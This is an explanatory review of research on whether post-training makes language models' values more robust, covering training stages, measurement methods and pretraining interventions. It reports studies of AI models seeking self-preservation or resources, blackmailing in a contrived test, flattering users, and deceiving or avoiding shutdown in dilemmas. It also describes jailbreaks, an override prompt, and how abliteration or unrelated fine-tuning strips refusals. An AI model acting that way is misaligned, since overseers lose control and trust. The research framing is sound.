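# Does more post-training make a language model's values more robust?

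## What post-training is and how robust values are measured

Post-training is the set of training steps that turns a language model from a text predictor into an assistant. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. When a user asks a base model a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because some of the text it learned from, such as exam papers, lists questions one after another. Post-training narrows the model's responses to helpful answers in one recognisable voice, and it also gives the model opinions, priorities and things it declines to do.

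People who rely on language models want to know whether a model's opinions and priorities will stay the same during a long conversation, when someone tries to trick it into abandoning them, or after another company trains it further. More post-training would plausibly make them more stable. Testing this requires deciding how to measure both the amount of post-training and the stability of the model's values, and neither decision is straightforward.

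### The stages and what they train on

The best documented recent case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then a shorter "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data, so the base model had seen some assistant-style text before post-training began.

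Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer collects prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives each example answer. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as minimising the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. The formula doesn't distinguish skills from opinions, so if the example answers favour one side on immigration, the model learns to favour that side as well as learning the grammar.

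Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which has been marked as better by a person, a model or a rule of thumb. A widely used version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against the model from before this stage. The model learns only from the difference between the two answers, so it learns little about stance from a pair in which both take the same one. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B wrote the better answers and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse ones, so the answers in each pair differ mainly in competence.

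The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe, introduced as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a program checks each, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight answers to an arithmetic problem are right, each right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, nothing changes. These rewards don't depend on tone or opinion. But about a fifth of the prompts in this stage of Olmo 3's reasoning version are general chat. Another language model grades those answers, so its preferences can affect the reward.

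Some companies add character training, which aims at traits and values instead of skills. Lambert writes in *An Introduction to Character Training* that it needs no new algorithms. Anthropic made it an explicit training stage in 2024 with its Claude 3 models. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has described writing down a trait, then having the model invent user messages relevant to it, answer them, and rank its answers by how well they fit the trait.

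The order of post-training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints (saved copies of a model) of several open model families. Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order, while one branch of Olmo 3 skipped SFT and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

### What "more" can count

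The simplest measure of the amount of post-training is the number of examples. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on 2,268,468 SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 104,869 reinforcement-learning prompts. These counts can't be meaningfully added, because an SFT example is one answer to imitate, while a reinforcement-learning prompt produces a group of long attempts. Repetition also inflates the SFT count. 752,997 of the examples come from a mathematics set that repeats each problem 16 times, so they cover only roughly 47,000 problems.

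Compute is also an imperfect measure of how much post-training a model has had. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about nine, but those nine days included trial runs at different learning rates, testing and hardware trouble. In the smaller model's reinforcement-learning run, generating answers used about 14 times as much compute as learning from them. The team later repeated that run with better software and got similar results in six days instead of fifteen.

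Another approach is to look at the effect of training and measure how far the model has moved from the base model. The usual yardstick is KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

Suppose a base model answers "yes" to a question about capital punishment half the time, and light training moves that to 60%. With the base model as P and the trained model as Q, the KL divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. If heavier training moves it to 90%, the divergence is about 0.51. The shift in percentage points is then four times as large, but the divergence is about 25 times as large. Swapping P and Q turns the 0.51 into 0.37, so a KL figure needs its direction stated. For free-form answers, the sum runs over all possible answers, and researchers estimate it from samples.

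KL divergence matters because two training runs can reach the same score while moving the model by very different amounts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that SFT and reinforcement learning could match each other on a new task while SFT moved the model much further. The distance also predicted how much of its other abilities the model lost, with R² = 0.96 on a toy image task and 0.71 in language models. KL measures distance well enough, but later results suggest it is an unreliable predictor of that loss. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that the correlation was often negative on one of two datasets, though with just six models per comparison.

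The share of the data that concerns values seems to be the more relevant number. Safety examples make up about 4% of the SFT data and 6% of the preference pairs used to train the Olmo 3 reasoning model, and its reinforcement-learning data has no safety category. This share is an incomplete measure, because data about other matters can also shift behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user regardless of the merits, more than doubled in Olmo 3 7B at the DPO stage. By contrast, the 32-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 after three more weeks of reinforcement learning without safety prompts.

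Finally, "more" post-training can mean more varied examples, which cover many kinds of situations instead of one. The two hypothetical models below have the same totals.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training examples | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Examples about values | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Situations in those examples | Single harmful requests, each with a refusal | Dilemmas, role-play, agent tasks, arguments over 20 turns |
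| KL from base, mathematics prompts | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| KL from base, value questions | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Average KL over both | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Model A and Model B are indistinguishable by number of examples and average distance. But Model A's answers on value questions are nearly the same as its base model's, and only Model B was trained on keeping a position when a user persistently pushes back.

### Values and their lookalikes

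Bhatia and colleagues define a model's values as the positions that underlie its answers to questions calling for a judgement, such as "Should we stop immigration?", rather than factual questions such as "What is the current immigration rate?" The position in a single answer is a stance, and a value on a topic is the average pattern of stances over many questions and answers. The definition covers only expressed values and leaves open whether the model has convictions in any deeper sense.

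A model's persona, the character it speaks as, can change while its other behaviour stays the same. Lambert shows answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, after fine-tuning towards different personalities. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all decline, each in its own manner. The refusal may still be only a habit, a learned link between a type of request and a type of reply, with no wider priority behind it. For example, a model can refuse every request for a weapon and still flatter its users.

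A model can give perfectly consistent answers without expressing any value, for example by always picking option A. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that models' survey answers become closer to random once researchers correct for the order and labels of the options. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) therefore requires answers to stay stable under changes that preserve meaning before treating them as values.

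### Four kinds of stress

Robustness is measured against a particular challenge, such as unfamiliar settings, long contexts, adversarial prompts or further training. Unfamiliar settings are topics, languages or tasks unlike those in training. Long contexts are conversations of many turns, or work sessions in which the model acts as an agent and its own earlier output accumulates. Adversarial prompts are messages designed to extract unwanted behaviour, such as "jailbreaks" that put a harmful request inside a story. Robustness to them is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Further training is any later fine-tuning, whether or not it is meant to undermine the model's values.

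Resistance to one of these is weak evidence of resistance to the others. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They then measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers matching the model's favoured group that switched to the other group's answer under stress. One group of models leaned Republican after the first of three training stages and Democratic after the last. In these models, a prompt to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer flipped 6% of answers, while fine-tuning on Republican answers flipped 83%.

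The same experiment shows why it is not enough to measure a model's values without putting them under pressure. Among models that ended up neutral between the parties after two training stages, the override prompt flipped 58% of answers if the first stage had also been neutral and 5% if it had leaned Democratic, even though their scores after training were about the same. These are multiple-choice answers from one mid-sized model, so the size of the gap may differ for other models or question formats, but a test that put no pressure on the models' values probably could not have found it.

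Adversarial test results also depend partly on chance differences between pretraining runs, which will affect any comparison of two released models on a few chosen attacks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of each of 75 small base models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. The most effective of 91 attack templates against one copy was also the most effective against the other in 67% of pairs. The figure fell to 27% when the two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

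### How researchers measure values

The easiest way to measure a model's values is to give it a questionnaire, often one written for people. Some comparisons of released models rely on moral questionnaires of this kind. The obvious weakness is that answers can depend on wording. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models' answers to the World Values Survey sometimes changed depending on whether "God" was capitalized or how "organisation" was spelled. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a 2.1-point gap between languages in GPT-3.5's economic score on the Political Compass test, but the gap disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the items.

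Language models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour badly, and better-worded questions would not fix this. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too much, and compared the models' answers with human ratings of 2,500 open-ended responses. The average correlation was 0.09, and the highest was 0.40, for verbosity.

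Stance classification labels the positions a model takes in its answers, so it does not rely on the model's description of itself. Bhatia and colleagues asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, drew five free-form answers per question, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases and agreed with 92% of the labels. The results still depend on the judge, and a "neutral" label can cover a balanced argument as well as an evasion. Contreras also gives reason for caution about model judges, since on one trait, responsiveness, models' self-reports tracked the ratings of language-model judges (0.53) far better than those of humans (0.18).

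Forced choices measure how a model ranks its values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a model endorsing both honesty and helpfulness reveals its ranking only when the two conflict. In a test that Lambert describes, the model must adopt one of two traits without announcing which. A judge identifies the trait in each of 25,000 responses, and Elo ratings, as used in chess, rank about 150 traits by their wins. However, forced choices are artificial. *Mind the Gap* warns that binary choices are highly sensitive to framing, and the studies reviewed in *GYROval* disagree even about the direction of the distortion.

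Behavioural scenarios place the model in a situation and record what it chooses. Their scores seem to depend less on wording than questionnaire scores do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores varied across five phrasings of the instructions by 2.5% for scenarios and 9.3% for a questionnaire. A scenario with an obvious right answer mostly tests whether the model recognises that answer, so *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared self-reports only with scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. The self-reports still often failed to predict which of 25 models would show more of a trait. A written dilemma also still differs from a real task with tools and consequences.

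Researchers can also read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. However, *Represented but misread* found that post-training changes how models use what they represent, so the same reading may mean different things before and after training.

### What developers disclose

The Allen Institute released Olmo 3's weights from the end of each training stage, along with the data, code and training logs. Anyone can count the safety examples or find the 290 prompts about the model's own identity. The documentation also describes decisions that counting value examples would not reveal, such as removing SFT examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values and choosing final checkpoints partly by informal "vibe tests".

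Most developers publish far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers out of 100, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies tend to report evaluations of capabilities and risks, and they are most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their models. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, in the bottom half. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4.

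Some companies publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Neither document gives the number of training examples, the share that concerns values, or the situations they cover. Lambert, who works on post-training himself, wrote in 2026 that character training was still largely unexplored in the public literature, and that one company may work hard at a mediocre specification while another barely follows an excellent one. Outsiders comparing two commercial models usually know who made them and how they score, but have to guess how they were trained.

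## What each stage of post-training does to a model's values

Researchers can run these stages on open models and save a copy every few hundred steps to see what changes. Bhatia and colleagues did this to find out when a model takes on the positions it later expresses on topics such as immigration and abortion. They used four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3.

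Their 550 questions come from PRISM, a set of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for language models. For each answer, GPT-4o's stance classification gives a probability of support, neutrality and opposition. Averaging these over all answers on a topic T gives v(T, s), the probability that the model takes stance s. Two measures then describe how v changes over a training stage:

drift magnitude = v(T, s) at the end − v(T, s) at the start

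drift time = steps until v(T, s) is within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point ÷ all steps in the stage

Suppose a model is neutral on immigration 20% of the time before a 10,000-step stage and 60% of the time after it, and gets close to 60% by step 1,000. The drift magnitude is 0.4 and the drift time is 0.1. A short drift time means little when the magnitude is small, because a stance that hardly moves is close to its highest or lowest value from the start.

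### Supervised fine-tuning moves values early

SFT changed the models' stances quickly. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first 9% of training steps. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

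The training data explains much of this difference. Bhatia and colleagues ran their stance classifier on the training examples most similar to their questions and found that 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The people who built these datasets wanted models to follow instructions and weren't trying to teach political views. A developer who chooses SFT data for its effect on benchmark scores is therefore also choosing the opinions in it, which the developer may not have read.

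The model's opinions can also end up more lopsided than the training data. In their survey experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the share of training answers that came from one of two groups, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, a model trained on a 70–30 mix typically sided with the majority more than 70% of the time. This happened whether the researchers used SFT alone or added DPO, reinforcement learning or both, although the effect was weakest when reinforcement learning came last. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the mix in the data.

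There is some evidence that SFT matters as much in a large commercial model. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only Gemini's SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production models. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team warns against applying this result to other model families, and the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining.

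### Preference pairs that hold the same values

Bhatia and colleagues next put their SFT models through preference optimisation on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular public sets of answer pairs. They compared three algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the SFT model.
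- DPO needs no reward model, but it still uses the SFT model as its reference point.
- SimPO drops the comparison with the SFT model. It requires the better answer's average log-probability per token to exceed the worse one's by a fixed margin.

They conclude that preference optimization causes little or no value drift, but a safer conclusion is that ordinary preference data usually moves values less than SFT can, with exceptions on some topics. DPO changed the probability of a supportive answer by 0.02 on immigration and 0.01 on climate change. But on climate change, PPO raised that probability by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27, both more than the 0.15 shift that SFT on Alpaca produced on immigration.

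Bhatia and colleagues propose that this happens because the chosen and rejected answers take much the same stance (a small value gap). Most pairs in the two datasets differ in length, tone or style, so they teach the model little about stance.

To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers with a large value gap. For prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets, they had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was.

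The algorithms shifted the model's values by very different amounts. On immigration, PPO left Llama-3-3B's support unchanged when the data favoured support and lowered it by only 0.02 when the data favoured opposition. The KL penalty kept the model near its starting point, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift. DPO raised support by 0.53 when the data favoured support. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model towards opposition but did not make it the main stance. SimPO raised support by 0.15. Its training signal fades once the preferred answer is ahead by the required margin.

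DPO's uneven effect makes sense given what this kind of training aims at. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard result for a model that maximises reward under a KL penalty:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the old probabilities, so the outcome depends on where the model started. Suppose the reward multiplies the odds of a stance by four. A model that took this stance half the time will take it 80% of the time, but one that took it 10% of the time will reach only 31%. Real training runs don't reach this optimum exactly, but the formula shows why the same preference data can strengthen a stance in one model and fail to reverse the opposite stance in another.

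### Stage by stage on open models

Open models with a released checkpoint for each stage allow a similar comparison on full training recipes. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as particular kinds of people, changing one attribute at a time, such as high or low tolerance for risk. They defined a persona effect as the change this caused in the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B. If an effect is x before a training stage and y after it, the simplest description of the stage is y = g·x, with a single multiplier g for all 57 attributes. For example, g = 1.5 fits a stage that turns effects of 0.4 and 1.0 into 0.6 and 1.5, but no single multiplier fits one that turns them into 0.2 and 1.8.

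| Model | Error left by one multiplier, base to SFT | Error left by one multiplier, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 | 63% | 31% |
| Olmo 3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | 64% | 22% |

The percentages are relative to the error from assuming that the stage changed nothing. DPO mostly scaled existing persona effects up or down together, while SFT changed their relative sizes. In Olmo 3, for example, SFT strengthened the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this difference between the stages might arise because smaller changes are easier to describe with one multiplier. Olmo 3 is the best evidence against that explanation, because its two stages changed persona effects by similar amounts. The study measures how models portray other people, so it is only indirect evidence about the values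 the models express by default.

Other behaviours can rise and fall between stages. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 on 76 tasks for signs of instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like resources or self-preservation because they help with almost any goal. The share of answers showing this tendency was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but below 25% in the final model. With so few tasks, the confidence intervals after SFT (16–36%) and DPO (28–49%) overlap, so part of the early rise could be chance. Even so, testing only the SFT and final checkpoints would have missed the rise.

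The effect of the later stages also depends on what researchers test. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, found no systematic change in Olmo 3's risk preferences from either DPO or reinforcement learning. But Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Olmo 3's preference data made a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks than it had been after SFT.

Apart from the jailbreak result, these comparisons show when a value or behaviour appears, not how well it withstands pressure. A model could settle on a position in the first 9% of SFT and still abandon it as soon as a user objects. In the survey experiment by Liu and colleagues, an early leaning towards one party made models harder to sway with prompts, but a later change of position could be easy to undo. When the researchers partly reversed the weight changes from the final stage, 59% of answers flipped in models that had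 moved from Republican to Democratic over two stages of training, compared with none in models that had leaned Republican throughout.

A second round of SFT could undo the first, so the values a model learns first are not necessarily permanent. For all 11 starting models, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought their answers back to neutral. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and for some models, no mix restored neutrality when the training path included reinforcement learning. The first stage was always SFT, so the experiment can't show whether early values resist prompts because they came first or because SFT taught them.

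### Predicting values from the training data

If the data has this much influence, developers would like to know what values it will teach before they train on it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026; a different Liu) tried to predict how training on one value changes others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained separate copies of four base models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They measured the effect on all 66 using 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions.

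They scored each effect as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. If a model acts on a value in a fraction a of the scenarios before training and a′ after it, a rise scores (a′ − a)/(1 − a) and a fall scores (a′ − a)/a. Going from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, because the largest possible rise was 40 percentage points.

Values with similar written descriptions were not much more likely to change together. The rank correlation between description similarity and the measured effects was 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activations on answers that follow a value with those on answers that violate it gave better predictions. The best of these reached 0.45, against a practical ceiling of about 0.89. Activations therefore predict the side effects of training on a value better than its description does, though the predictions are still far from reliable.

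The same measure also partly predicted how firmly models held their values. The researchers trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation as if the model had written it. Models trained on sets whose values had similar internal representations were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. Every set had six values, so the difference came from the content of the training rather than the number of values. However, the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it comes from one model under one kind of pressure.

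Bhalla and colleagues directly studied what a model learns from preference data. They broke the model's activations into features that correspond to recognisable concepts, then tested which features distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. They also found that altering 5% of the SFT prompts and 5% of the preference prompts to display traits such as overconfidence or conflict avoidance was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to pick up each trait.

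In another post, the team at Google DeepMind reports that trying to remove a trait by deleting the SFT examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly. The traits they examined included negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. If a trait survives the removal of its obvious examples, counting those examples will underestimate the data's effect on that trait.

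### Steadier answers

Several studies find that post-training makes a model's answers about itself more stable. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions, asking each question 27 times with different prompts and sampling settings. The tuned models' answers varied 40% less on the Big Five personality traits and 45% less on self-regulation.

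These steadier self-descriptions were poor predictors of how the models behaved. Han and colleagues compared 12 instruction-tuned models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. The base models did not take the behavioural tests, so the study can't show whether post-training made behaviour steadier.

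Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, found a similar pattern after fine-tuning models on essays by people with known personality profiles. Variation in the models' questionnaire answers fell by about 15–33%. But when they prompted each model to take on each of the 32 combinations of high and low scores on the five traits, no fine-tuned model reproduced more than two combinations exactly, when guessing would get one. The variation figures pool answers across all 32 personalities, so part of the fall may be due to the models becoming worse at distinguishing them.

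In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, however, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. The base version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent across related questions than the chat version. The fine-tuned models, like the human participants, were more consistent on women's rights than on euthanasia.

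The two results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, while Han and colleagues compared the answers it produced. A base model could have no position on a question and give "yes" and "no" equal probability however the question is worded. It would look perfectly consistent in the first study because its probabilities never change, but its answers would vary at random in the second.

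### When firmness becomes a cost

Post-training can also make it harder for a model to adopt another point of view when a user has good reason to ask for one. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions on tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones. The tuned versions were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary capability tests with examples in the prompt, the tuned versions did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. They could still use examples to work out what a task required, but had more trouble when the examples called for answers unlike the ones they would normally give.

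Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, traced this loss during training using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side. Early in SFT, the models already chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became less able to answer from the other side when the prompt described it and told them to. DPO and reinforcement learning from preferences had the same effect in the models trained with them, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse.

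Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. In most cases the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested perspective. Dierking and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 a small amount of extra training in matching answers to perspectives. Its ability to follow either side rose from near zero to over 90%. Without instructions, it still mostly chose the side it had originally learned. The training questions closely resembled the test prompts, so some of this recovery may be specific to their wording.

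The prompts in this experiment are similar to the override prompts that tested firmness in the Republican and Democratic models. Both tell a model to give an answer it would not otherwise choose. Keeping the original answer counts as stability in the override tests but as a lost ability in this experiment.

The right description depends on the request. Someone who says they are vegan should get a vegan recipe, even if the model normally suggests meat, and a model simulating a varied population should give varied answers. But a user who wants help making a weapon should not get it by describing a culture that approves. Firmness is useful for limits that should hold for every user, and much less useful for questions on which users reasonably disagree. The extra training on Llama 3.1 suggests that a model can keep a stable default and still follow other perspectives, but Dierking and colleagues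 did not test whether this training also made the model easier to manipulate.

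## Values taught before post-training

The experiments described so far started from finished base models and varied the post-training. But a base model has already learned from a great deal of text about right and wrong, and about AI, so two models with identical post-training may still differ in how robust their values are. Several research groups have tested this by changing the text a model sees before post-training. One group also varied the share of safety examples in post-training, which is directly relevant to whether more post-training makes values more robust.

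### Comments inside ordinary documents

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the assistant's values from the first token of pretraining. They had a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, write short first-person comments on pretraining documents, based on a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and power. For example, a comment on a passage about a scam could explain what is wrong with deceiving people and cite the relevant article.

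Each comment appears at a random point in its document, after a marker that also opens the assistant's turn in later conversations. The model can't use the comment when predicting the rest of the document, so it still learns the original text. All the documents that a classifier rated harmful got a comment, as did an equal amount of other text, for a total of about 10% of documents. The comments made up about 0.55% of the 500 billion training tokens.

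The researchers trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model:

- The plain version saw no comments.
- The filtered version saw no comments and did not learn from the harmful documents.
- The early version saw comments throughout pretraining.
- The late version saw them only in midtraining, which here means the final phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero.
- The early-and-late version saw every comment twice, once in each phase.

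All five then went through the same SFT on 300,000 single-turn conversations. By default, 10% of these were safety examples and the rest were ordinary requests. Qwen wrote all the answers, with the constitution in its instructions.

On 678 four-option questions about what to do in a realistic situation, the early version chose the option that fits the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the plain version and 25% for guessing. AIRiskDilemmas is an existing set of two-option dilemmas that the early version's training did not target. In one, an AI must either report fabricated results in a life-saving drug trial or hide them to keep the drug available. The early version chose risky actions about 18 percentage points less often than the plain version and 19 points less often than the late one. But the plain version did best on dilemmas about resisting human correction.

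The results for jailbreaks were different. All three versions with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the plain and filtered versions, but the two that saw comments in midtraining did better than the early version.

The value scores have several limitations. Minder and colleagues wrote the constitution questions themselves, and the three people who checked a sample of the answers were co-authors. The dilemmas came from another group, but Minder and colleagues judged only 42.8% of the risk labels correct and dropped the other dilemmas. The ranking of the five versions was the same with the original labels. The models were also too small to answer multiple-choice questions reliably and picked the first option about 95% of the time, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each option across different orderings. This shows which action a model leans towards, which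 may not be what it would do in a real task.

### More safety examples, much the same values

Minder and colleagues then varied the safety share of the SFT data from 0% to 60%. They kept the total at 300,000 conversations, so safety examples replaced ordinary ones:

| Safety share | Safety examples | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300,000 |
| 5% | 15,000 | 285,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 270,000 |
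| 30% | 90,000 | 210,000 |
| 60% | 180,000 | 120,000 |

The attack success rate fell sharply once the data included any safety examples, but fell only modestly further beyond a 5% share. Scores on the constitution questions and the dilemmas hardly changed. At every share, the two versions with early comments scored highest on both, and all three versions with comments resisted attacks better than the other two.

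The amount of safety training therefore affected how well the models refused attacks, up to a point, but made little difference to their broader values. Minder and colleagues conclude that pretraining determines the values, but their experiment doesn't quite show this. Even the mix with no safety examples contained 300,000 answers that Qwen had written with the constitution in its instructions. The sweep changed how many examples dealt with harmful requests, but every model still got a lot of training in the constitution's values.

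In another test, they replaced Qwen's answers with the original answers to the same prompts, and the attack success rate of the early-and-late version rose from 12% to 39%. The early version's advantage on the dilemmas also depended on the matching answers. Before post-training, the early and plain versions scored almost the same on the constitution questions (52.1% and 49.3%), and most of the gap appeared only after SFT.

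Pretraining seems to have taught the early version something that suitable post-training could bring out. In one check, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early version still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the plain version never did.

Refusals were also easier to remove than values. Minder and colleagues used a technique called abliteration to delete an internal direction that drives refusal in the models. This made all the models vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those trained on comments lost the most resistance. But the versions with early comments kept their lead on the constitution questions and dilemmas.

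### Training on chemistry

Skills training after post-training can weaken values even when it is unrelated to them. Minder and colleagues trained all five versions on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry text. Before this training, the versions complied with about 2% of harmful requests that used no jailbreak. Afterward they complied with between 20% and 60%, depending on the version. Scores on the constitution questions and dilemmas fell too. The versions with early comments still scored higher on values than the others, but early comments did not clearly protect against the loss of refusals.

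Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training data, equal to 5% of the chemistry set, brought the success rate back to about 2% for every version and largely restored the value scores. This is slightly odd, because adding many more safety examples had barely changed the value scores in the sweep. The replayed examples may have restored the models' ability to answer as the assistant, without needing to teach the values again. The fall in value scores is also hard to measure exactly, because chemistry training left the models less able to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change how they asked the questions.

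### Stories about well-behaved AI

Another approach is to add documents about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up the behaviour that its training text attributes to AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and wrote questions in which an AI has the chance to deceive people, seek power or avoid shutdown, but can choose a better-behaved alternative. For some questions, they generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and science fiction, showing AIs in similar situations. They left the other questions without matching documents to test whether the effect would spread to them.

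| Base model's training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, perhaps because the filtered model had seen very little about how an AI should act in such situations.

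The difference persisted after post-training. After the same SFT and DPO, and when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned-AI documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap remained even though the SFT data included 150,000 safety examples. But those examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, while the test questions were about AIs deceiving people or escaping control, so more relevant safety training might have narrowed the gap further.

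After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

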